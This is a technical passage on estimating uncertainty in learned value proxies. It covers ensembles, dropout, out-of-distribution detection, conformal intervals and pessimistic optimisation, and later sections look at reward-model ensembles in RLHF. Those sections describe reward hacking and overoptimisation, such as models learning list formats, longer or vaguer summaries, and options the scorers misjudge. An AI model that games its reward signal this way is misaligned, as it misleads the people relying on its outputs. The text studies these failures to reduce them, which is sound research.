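$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid s, \theta)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid s, \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

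For a yes-or-no label, a model that gives "yes" a probability of $p$ expects a variance of $p(1-p)$. The noise term averages this over the models, and the epistemic term measures how much $p$ differs between them. With four models:

| Probabilities of "yes" | Average | Noise | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

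The two rows that average 0.50 have the same total variance, but more examples would help only where the models disagree. The bottom row has almost no uncertainty of either kind. But all four models are wrong if they have learned Yudkowsky's rule B and the situation is a molecular smiley face.

A confident score, close to 0 or 1, isn't necessarily trustworthy. A common check is *calibration*. If a concept is well calibrated, about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 should be positive. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on the activations of four small open models to tell whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. The probes ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.775, but their probabilities were off by 34 percentage points on average. Rescaling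 the probabilities with extra labelled cases cut the error to about 14 points, but people usually hope for 5 or less. Calibration is also an average, so a well-calibrated probe can still be confidently wrong about any kind of case that is rare in the test.

### Disagreement between trained models

To build a *deep ensemble*, developers train $M$ networks on the same examples, each from a different random starting point. They use the average $\bar U$ as the score and the spread as the error bar:

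$$\sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(U_i(s) - \bar U(s)\right)^2$$

Training on the same examples makes the networks give similar answers in familiar situations, but elsewhere their answers can differ because each network starts from different random weights. In the earlier case where people supplied only $V(0) = 0$ and $V(1) = 1$, one network might learn $s$ and another $s^2$. At $s = 10$ they give 10 and 100, so the score is 55 with an error bar of 45, which reflects the real uncertainty. If both learn $s^2$, the score is 100 and the error bar is 0, even though the examples still don't determine the value at $s = 10$.

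Jiménez and colleagues produced this kind of failure with a single input variable. They generated data from a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, with almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, with a lot of noise. They trained the networks with regularisation, which favours simpler functions and is usually needed when data are limited. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations on the left, so they agreed with each other but were badly wrong. The formula gave a low epistemic term there and counted the networks' mistakes as noise. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that more examples wouldn't help in the region where they would have helped most.

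An ensemble also underestimates the ordinary spread. Its members all see the same examples, so their disagreement reflects their random starts but not the chance in which examples people supplied. When the researchers trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh data sets, the full spread was larger than a ten-network ensemble had indicated. Training each network on a different random resample of one data set still underestimated it.

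Robotics researchers have used disagreement within an ensemble to test a robot's controller before deployment. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of critics, networks that predict how much reward the controller will earn. An extra training term makes the critics' predictions differ on data from simulations with altered physics. The developers then run the critics on a small recorded data set from the setting where the robot will work. If the variance of the predictions is below a chosen threshold, they treat the controller as ready. Otherwise they widen the range of simulated physics and train again.

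The method assumes that the critics are well trained and that the recorded data represent the real setting. Danesh and colleagues prove that the correct predictions move by at least a certain amount when the physics changes, but the critics can still agree with each other when this happens. Their disagreement comes from the altered simulations, so we have most reason to trust it for changes similar to the simulated ones.

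### Approximate Bayesian methods

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of a network's parameters, raises the probability of the settings that fit the examples, and averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by probability. The spread of those predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network with millions of parameters. The *Laplace approximation* instead trains one network as usual and then fits a bell curve around its parameters.

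*Monte Carlo dropout* is simpler. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off afterwards. If they leave it on and run the same situation through the network $T$ times, each time with a new random pattern $m_t$ of missing units, the scores differ slightly. Their spread is the error bar:

$$\sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U(s; m_t) - \bar U(s)\right)^2$$

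For a probe with the raw score $w \cdot h$, the result has a simple form. If dropout removes each activation with probability $q$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2.$$

The formula for the error bars doesn't include the number of training examples or compare $h$ with those examples. Two probes with the same $w$ get the same error bars, even if one was trained on 100 labels and the other on a million. A bizarre input that barely activates the units the probe relies on gets a much smaller error bar than a familiar input that activates them strongly.

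*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that would remain even if the Bayesian calculation were exact. As familiar examples accumulate, the learner becomes sure of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty shrinks, although the world contains as many unfamiliar things as before. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a Bayesian layer on top of a fixed image network to separate planes, dogs and trucks. The more pictures of these it was trained on, the worse it became at flagging anything else. The argument applies only if the familiar examples settle every parameter, as they can in a single layer. Since $s$ and $s^2$ are equal at 0 and 1, no number of examples at those points would decide between them, and a learner that considered both plausible would stay uncertain about $s = 10$.

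Dropout's error bars may still be good enough for deciding when a model should not answer. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) uses them in concept bottleneck models, which score concepts that people can check, such as a bluish-white veil over a mole, and then make a diagnosis from those scores alone. The system abstains on any concept whose dropout spread exceeds a fixed threshold. It uses concepts one at a time, choosing whichever best separates the remaining diagnoses, and drops any that turn out not to affect the result. Across five collections of medical images, 9.6% of its correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with 27.1% for the strongest earlier method.

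Abstention may contribute little to ReCAP's reliability. Two older methods that used dropout uncertainty were less reliable on average than one that didn't. ReCAP's explanations contained about 2 concepts instead of 4.7, which leaves fewer chances for a mistake. In a simulation where every method used the same number of concepts, their reliability differed by less than a percentage point, though ReCAP was still more reliable at equal lengths on real images of blood cells. ReCAP assumes that the true concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the diagnosis, and that the same image always gets the same concept scores. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the choice of which concepts to look at, so the scores could still be wrong.

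### Distance and density

Developers can also measure how far a situation is from the training examples. A popular choice is the Mahalanobis distance between its activations $h$ and the nearest class:

$$d^2(s) = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations usually vary within a class. A deviation of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where the typical variation is 3, but as 30 in a direction where it is 0.1.

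The distance can only reflect features that the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on planes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The AUC for telling the dogs from familiar pictures was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training hadn't required it to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Bigger networks learn more features, but most of them are irrelevant to any one kind of unfamiliar picture and obscure the useful ones. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures to keep only the most useful directions, the AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Those directions made detection worse on other unfamiliar pictures, so developers couldn't have picked them in advance.

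Distance from the training questions can also overstate how badly a probe will do. Mishra and colleagues tested their probes on questions that members of the public had posted on a forum. These were further from the training questions than two exam collections were, by every surface measure. Yet the probes for the two larger models still worked fairly well on them, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.68, and did much worse on one of the exam collections.

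Another approach is to train a generative model, which estimates the probability $p(s)$ of each situation under the training distribution, and to flag situations where it is low. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) recounts that such models sometimes give unfamiliar data a higher probability than their own training data. Li and colleagues give an example in which a better density model is a worse detector. Familiar cases come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases flags values far from 0 in either direction, and it ranks a random unfamiliar case as stranger than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, flags larger values and ranks the pair correctly about 92% of the time. The best detector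 would use the ratio of the two densities, but nobody knows the density of unfamiliar cases beforehand.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts error bars with a guarantee on any concept, however bad. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Set aside $n$ situations where V is known and that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the error $|U - V|$ for each one.
3. Sort the errors and let $q$ be number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate.
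4. For a new situation $s$, report the interval from $U(s) - q$ to $U(s) + q$.

With 99 situations and $\alpha = 10\%$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 old situations and the new one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than $q$:

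$$\Pr\left(|U(s) - V(s)| \le q\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Jiménez and colleagues note that this guarantee holds for any sample size and any model, but that it doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to noise. The guarantee is also an average over situations, like the error rates in learning theory.

Selecting for high scores breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, where U equals V up to 3 and V falls after that, about 739 of every 740 random candidates have no error. If we set aside 99 random candidates to compute the interval, the 90th smallest error is almost certainly 0, so the interval has no width. This is fine for ordinary candidates, but the highest-scoring of a million typically gets an interval from 4.86 to 4.86 when its true value is −0.72.

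Developers may also have no measurements of V at all in the setting they care about, only in earlier ones. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, work out an interval for this case. For each earlier setting they record how far the proxy's estimate was from the target's. They then calculate the average gap $\hat\rho$ and how much the gap really varies between settings, $\hat\gamma$, after removing the part due to sampling noise. If the proxy's estimate in the new setting is $\hat U$ with standard error $\sigma$, the 95% interval is

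$$\hat U - \hat\rho \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \hat\gamma^2}.$$

In an invented example, a classifier estimates that 12% of the comments on a new website are toxic, with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the naive interval runs from 11% to 13%. On earlier sites, the classifier overestimated by 2 points on average, and its error varied between sites with a standard deviation of 3 points. Adjusting for this gives an interval from 4% to 16%. Scoring more comments on the new site would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from how the classifier's error varies between sites.

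On real comments from 25 publications, the naive intervals overlapped the intervals from human labels 64% of the time, and the adjusted ones did so 96% of the time. The naive intervals were half as wide as those from human labels, and the adjusted ones were 1.3 times as wide. Overlapping is also easier than containing the true value. The method assumes that the gap in a new setting comes from the same normal distribution as the gaps in the old ones, which is close to the earlier exchangeability assumption, applied to whole settings. The researchers say that the method can't correct for a new setting where the proxy relates to the target in a way they have never seen.

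### A concept as a cloud of directions

Probes are cheap, so developers can train many of them. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) draws many sets of labelled examples for the same concept, trains a probe on each, and fits a normal distribution to the resulting vectors. The concept is then a cloud of directions instead of a single one. If the cloud has mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$, the score of a situation with activations $h$ has mean $\mu_w \cdot h$ and variance

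$$h^\top \Sigma_w h,$$

so the error bar is wide when $h$ points in a direction on which the probes disagree. Some concept bottleneck models instead learn the error bar directly. In the version that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes, one set of weights turns the activations into a mean score for each concept and another set turns them into a variance. The variance is then a learned concept too, and may itself be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

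A set of probes has the same weakness as a deep ensemble. If the tanks in every set of examples are under cloudy skies, all the probes' vectors will point partly towards clouds, and the spread of their directions will stay small.

### Probes and steering in new conditions

Researchers disagree about whether the direction that a probe finds for "true" is a stable feature of a model or an accident of the training data. Tests often change the topic, wording and data set at once, which makes a failure hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues changed them one at a time. They took 500 questions from a US medical exam and had a language model rewrite each in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet English. They trained the probes on the textbook versions.

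| What changed | Average drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian exam questions, the probes performed close to chance. Rewriting the questions in the format of the US exam made almost no difference (0.559 instead of 0.561). By elimination, the researchers suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. Training on all four styles recovered much of the performance lost to changes in style, so that loss came mostly from a gap in the training data. The best cut-off varied more across styles than the ranking did, ranging from 0.04 to 1.00 for one model.

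Other probes show a similar pattern. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on later versions of the models they were trained on. The relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees in the later versions, but the probes ranked requests about as well as before. A vector rotated by 35 degrees still has 82% of its length along the old direction, which helps explain this. But a threshold set on one data set didn't carry over to another, and on new prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well a learner writes a foreign language did 37.9% worse on unfamiliar collections of essays, apparently because they had picked up on the language and topic. *Building Production-Ready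 Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

Steering is even less reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that steering often carries over poorly to unfamiliar prompts or even to slight rewordings. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual activation differences that make up the vector pointed in similar directions, which developers can check beforehand. If they don't, the concept may have no single direction.

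### A bound on concept error

Concept labels often exist for one collection of images but not for the one that matters. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, borrow a result from learning theory to limit the error of a concept that moves between them:

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \Omega + \lambda$$

$E$ is the average error on each collection, $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of images, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single probe for both collections. $d$ measures how different the collections look. To estimate it, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two collections' activations apart and calculate $d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. $d$ is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. At 2, the bound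 is useless because it allows an error of 1, the largest possible. Even when the classifier is wrong a quarter of the time, $d$ adds 0.5 to the bound.

The estimate needs no concept labels for the new collection. In tests with artificial images of coloured shapes, $d$ had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the probes' actual errors across pairs of collections, so it could rank collections by risk even where the bound itself was loose.

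Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible. They assume that the images differ between collections but the right label for an image stays the same. This is reasonable for "striped" but would be wrong for "fruit" if the old labels came from botanists and the new users are cooks. Comparing the images would not reveal the problem.

High accuracy on the final task can hide bad concepts. When the researchers trained the concept scores on unrelated patterns, the scores were right 98% of the time on those patterns and 77% on the shapes. A classifier trained on these scores still named every shape correctly, because it had adapted to their mistakes. A classifier that applied the proper definitions of the shapes to the same scores was right only 21% of the time.

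When they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the concepts were still 98% accurate, but accuracy was 56% with labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Random mistakes cancel out during training, while consistent ones, such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water, become part of the concept.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

In engineering, a safety claim usually covers a stated set of operating conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes out-of-distribution detection as noticing when a system has left those conditions. Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors aren't built to do this. A classifier's uncertainty shows whether it could assign a different label, and distance shows whether its activations are unusual, but either can be low for something completely new. In their tests of 14 image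 classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, methods based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. The classifiers were also uncertain about familiar pictures containing several objects.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "neither". It then recognised bottles and cans as "neither", but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about unusual pictures improved detection on most tests, but its concepts no longer held over part of their earlier range, and its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar things fell by more than 10%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network, using 21 detection methods, and found that more accurate versions were not reliably better at detection.

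*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, since the same situation can come from either. It also extends a "no free lunch" theorem to detection. Roughly, a useful detector must accept some things beyond its examples, and an unfamiliar distribution could consist of just those things. The paper also identifies cases where detection is learnable and gives algorithms for them, so the theorems mainly show that a detector needs assumptions about what the unfamiliar cases will be like.

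Flawed tests also cause some of the poor results. In a reply to Li and colleagues, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data in its "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. The paper presents this as adding to their criticism, not refuting it.

Even a perfect detector would only report whether a situation is unfamiliar, which doesn't settle whether the concept is right about it. On the earlier examples, it would do this:

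| Situation | Familiar? | Is the concept right? | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new smile | yes | yes | correctly silent |
| A galaxy, under rule B | no | yes | false alarm |
| A molecular smiley face, under rule B | no | no | useful alarm |
| A plagiarised story, rated by fooled readers | yes | no | misses the error |

### Mistakes that models share

Suppose model $i$ makes an error of $b + n_i$, where $b$ is common to all the models and $n_i$ is specific to model $i$. The spread between the models measures only $n_i$. Averaging more models reduces the effect of $n_i$ but does not change $b$, which can be large even when the models agree.

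Most of a model's error can be shared across its answers to a question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to make rough estimates of 529 quantities. They collected 2.51 million answers and measured errors in powers of ten. For a typical model, 91% of the variance in the errors was common to all its answers to the same question, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. The 91% figure also implies that the spread of a model's answers is at most about 0.3 times its typical error, so an error bar based on that spread would be too small by a factor of at least three.

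Debate between copies of a model made the error bars worse. After three rounds, the copies' disagreement had fallen by 93%, but their shared error had barely changed. Errors from different models were a little more independent, with a correlation of 0.59 on the same question, compared with 0.91 for two answers from one model. However, no mixture of models beat the best single model.

Larger models share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors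 of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

A majority vote can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

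These studies could measure the shared error because the questions had known answers. For "helpful" or "human flourishing", the labels come from people, who can all be fooled in the same way. If readers miss plagiarism, a hundred networks trained on their marks will all give copied stories high scores. Conformal intervals calibrated on those readers' marks will reliably contain the marks, regardless of how good the stories are.

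Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several kinds of error bar together, treating each as a lower limit on the uncertainty, and using held-out data or expert judgement to check separately for bias. Held-out data from the same readers won't expose a mistake they share. Experts might notice the mistake, but only in cases that someone thinks to show them.

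## Acting on error bars by assuming the worse case

A system that has an error bar for every score can assume that doubtful options are worse than they look. This is *pessimism*, which ranks options by a low estimate of their value:

$$U(x) - k\,\sigma(x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the error bar and $k$ sets how cautious the system is.

In the earlier worked example, $U(x) = x$, and V equals U up to 3 and then falls by 2 for every 1 that U rises. Suppose the error bar is zero up to 3 and $x - 3$ after that. With $k = 2$, the pessimistic score beyond 3 is $x - 2(x-3) = 6 - x$, which falls as $x$ grows. The system therefore chooses $x = 3$, where V peaks. The error bar doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the penalty grows faster than U. Here the real error beyond 3 is $3(x-3)$, three times the error bar.

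If someone estimates $\sigma$ five times too small, the score becomes $x - \tfrac{2}{5}(x-3) = 0.6x + 1.2$, which rises forever:

| $x$ | U | Score with $\sigma = x - 3$ | Score with $\sigma$ five times too small | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | −4 | 7.2 | −11 |
| 100 | 100 | −94 | 61.2 | −191 |

To make the score fall again, $k$ has to be more than 5. At exactly 5, every option beyond 3 ties with 3.

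Developers who don't trust their error bars could set $k$ very high, but then the system rejects nearly everything. With $k = 100$, an option worth 10, give or take 0.1, loses to one that is certain to be worth 0.5. No value of $k$ helps where the error bar is zero but the score is wrong, as when every network in an ensemble has learned $s^2$ from the same two examples.

### The Bayesian correction

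In *The Optimizer's Curse*, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) propose another way to use error bars, which is to correct for the overestimate that comes from picking the option with the highest score. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this still held when Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the numbers from one of their simulations.

They start with a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are, and treat each estimate as evidence. If true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and everything is normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

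$$\hat V = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(U - m).$$

The wider the error bar, the more the estimate moves towards $m$. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the average surprise is zero after this correction, and that an option with a high but noisy estimate can rank below one with a more accurate estimate.

Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, five worth 10 and five worth −20, shows how the two methods compare. The agent's estimates of the bad actions were so noisy that it picked one about 90% of the time. Suppose it estimates a good action at 10, with an error bar of 2, and a bad one at 100, with an error bar of 100. If the agent knows the true mean and spread of the ten actions (−5 and 15), the Bayesian correction changes these estimates to 9.7 and −2.7. Pessimism with $k = 2$ changes them to 6 and −100. Both methods favour the good action. Pessimism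 would still pick a bad action about 5% of the time with $k = 2$ and about once in two million times with $k = 5$, while the Bayesian correction would practically never pick one.

The Bayesian correction can also raise an estimate that is suspiciously low, whereas pessimism only lowers estimates. If every option has the same error bar and prior, neither method changes their order.

The Bayesian correction needs values for $m$ and $\tau$. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar solution a year after Smith and Winkler, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such values from the options themselves. This works if the unfamiliar options resemble the familiar ones. In the worked example, the options up to 3 give no information about V at 100, so someone would have to supply a prior for it.

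### Treating a stated goal as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) derive uncertainty from the situations a designer had in mind when choosing a goal. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through.

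Their robot instead treats the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that works well on her own maps:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights in Alice's stated reward, $w^*$ is the list she really wants, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot takes her to be. The vector $\tilde\phi$ counts how much dirt, grass and so on a robot crosses, on average, when it follows $\tilde w$ on her maps. Those maps have no lava, so the weight that $w^*$ gives to lava has no effect on the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before Alice stated her reward.

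The robot then draws a sample of reward functions that are still plausible and picks the path with the highest worst-case total across the sample. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes 4 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour around the lava takes 8. Under the literal reward, the direct route is better, with a total of −4 against −8. If each lava square might add anything from −10 to +10, the direct route's worst case is −24, and the robot takes the detour.

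Maximising expected reward wouldn't keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it is the same as planning with the average reward function. Equally likely errors in both directions then cancel out, as in Armstrong's argument.

A worst-case comparison also needs a common zero point. If the developers measure every reward relative to option B, B scores 0 under every hypothesis, and option A can win only if it is better under all of them. Measuring relative to A would favour A instead. The researchers tried several reference points, and the robot's average behaviour on Alice's maps worked best.

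On test maps with 5% lava, their robot entered the lava much less often than one that took its reward literally. This held even when the robot had no "lava" category and got only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when Alice's reward used a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target and the robot planned from those labels.

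Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a serious drawback. The robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned it. They suggest that the robot should ask her about such things. The robot's hypotheses must also include something close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the rewards Alice can choose from don't have to include the true one, but the robot still needs a prior over possible true rewards. For instance, if the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would describe her wishes well, and all its hypotheses could be wrong.

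### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested pessimism on language models by training several reward models and lowering the score when the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data from different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

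In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30%, or up to about 75% when labels were flipped to add noise. The gold score didn't fall as n grew under the two cautious rules, but with noisy labels it did fall when the ensemble's scores were simply averaged.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced final performance.

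With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on their average score, but only by about 20% when training also penalised variance. A small variance could mean that the language model had kept to responses the reward models judged correctly, or that it had found responses they all misjudged. The higher gold scores suggest it had mostly done the first. But this experiment, like Gao and colleagues' original one, could not reveal a mistake shared by all human raters.

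Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found more problems when they used human preference data. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about responses that one of them had scored highest. Reward models with different base models disagreed more than those that shared one.

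On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the researchers used best-of-n sampling and had a larger reward model compare the results with the original model's summaries:

| What chose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same base model | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different base models | 90% |

Plain averaging was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Overoptimisation still occurred under reinforcement learning, though it was least severe for ensembles with different base models.

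Some failures went undetected by every member of the ensemble. After a model was trained for helpfulness, roughly half of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain a mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

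The rules for combining scores are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where $r$ ranges over the members' scores and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in inverse reward design.) A very large $\beta$ gives the average, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it −2:

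| $\beta$ | Full formula | Average minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the variance penalty produces a score far below any that the ten models gave.

Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite formula, in which uncertainty *raises* the score, from a common Bayesian description of reinforcement learning. Uncertainty therefore doesn't automatically lead to caution. They warn that the penalty helps only if the variance reflects real ignorance. Even under ideal assumptions, a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%.

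Penalising the variance $\sigma^2$ instead of the standard deviation changes the result of the worked example. With the original error bar, the best choice is $x = 3.5$, where V is 2. If $\sigma$ is five times too small, the search still stops, but only at $x = 15.5$, where V has fallen to −22.

Many newer methods try to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output heads performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs, including averaging the parameters of several reward models and sending different prompts to different parts of one network. Averaging the parameters leaves a single score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*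 (2026) applies the worst-case rule to training directly on people's comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the ensemble with one reward model that produces conformal prediction intervals, whose guarantee can fail when responses are selected for high scores.

Cautious scoring doesn't always beat a plain average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement each led to a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the average, a difference of one problem. Ensembles beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average. This was a hard test for any method, since the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

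In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that caution backfires. They trained three versions of a model on recorded preferences, each with a different penalty for moving away from its starting point, and then optimised each version against an ensemble. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. This is little evidence against pessimism, because three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the penalties restrict how far the model moves regardless of any error bar.

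### The error bar is another learned function

A system that maximises $U - k\sigma$ is still maximising a proxy, and this proxy can fail in all the ways $U$ can. Developers usually train the estimate of $\sigma$ on examples too, so it has its own domain of validity. The search now favours options whose scores are too high and whose error bars are too narrow.

Suppose the best familiar option scores 3, and every unfamiliar option has $U = 10$ and a correct error bar of 10. With $k = 2$, the unfamiliar options should all score −10. But if the estimated error bar is below 3.5 for one unfamiliar option in 10,000, that option scores above 3. A search through 10 unfamiliar options has about a 0.1% chance of finding such an option, and a search through 100,000 is almost certain to find one.

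Developers would face the same problem if they put an error bar on the error bar and penalised that as well, because they would have to learn the second error bar too, and it might also be too narrow somewhere. The same is true of any further error bars they add.

The extra level is still useful if the two kinds of mistake are independent. If one option in 1,000 has a badly inflated score and one in 1,000 has an error bar that is far too narrow, only one in a million has both. In an ensemble, though, the mistakes tend to occur together. The reward models that overrated lists also agreed with each other about them, so the error bars were too narrow to reveal the mistake.

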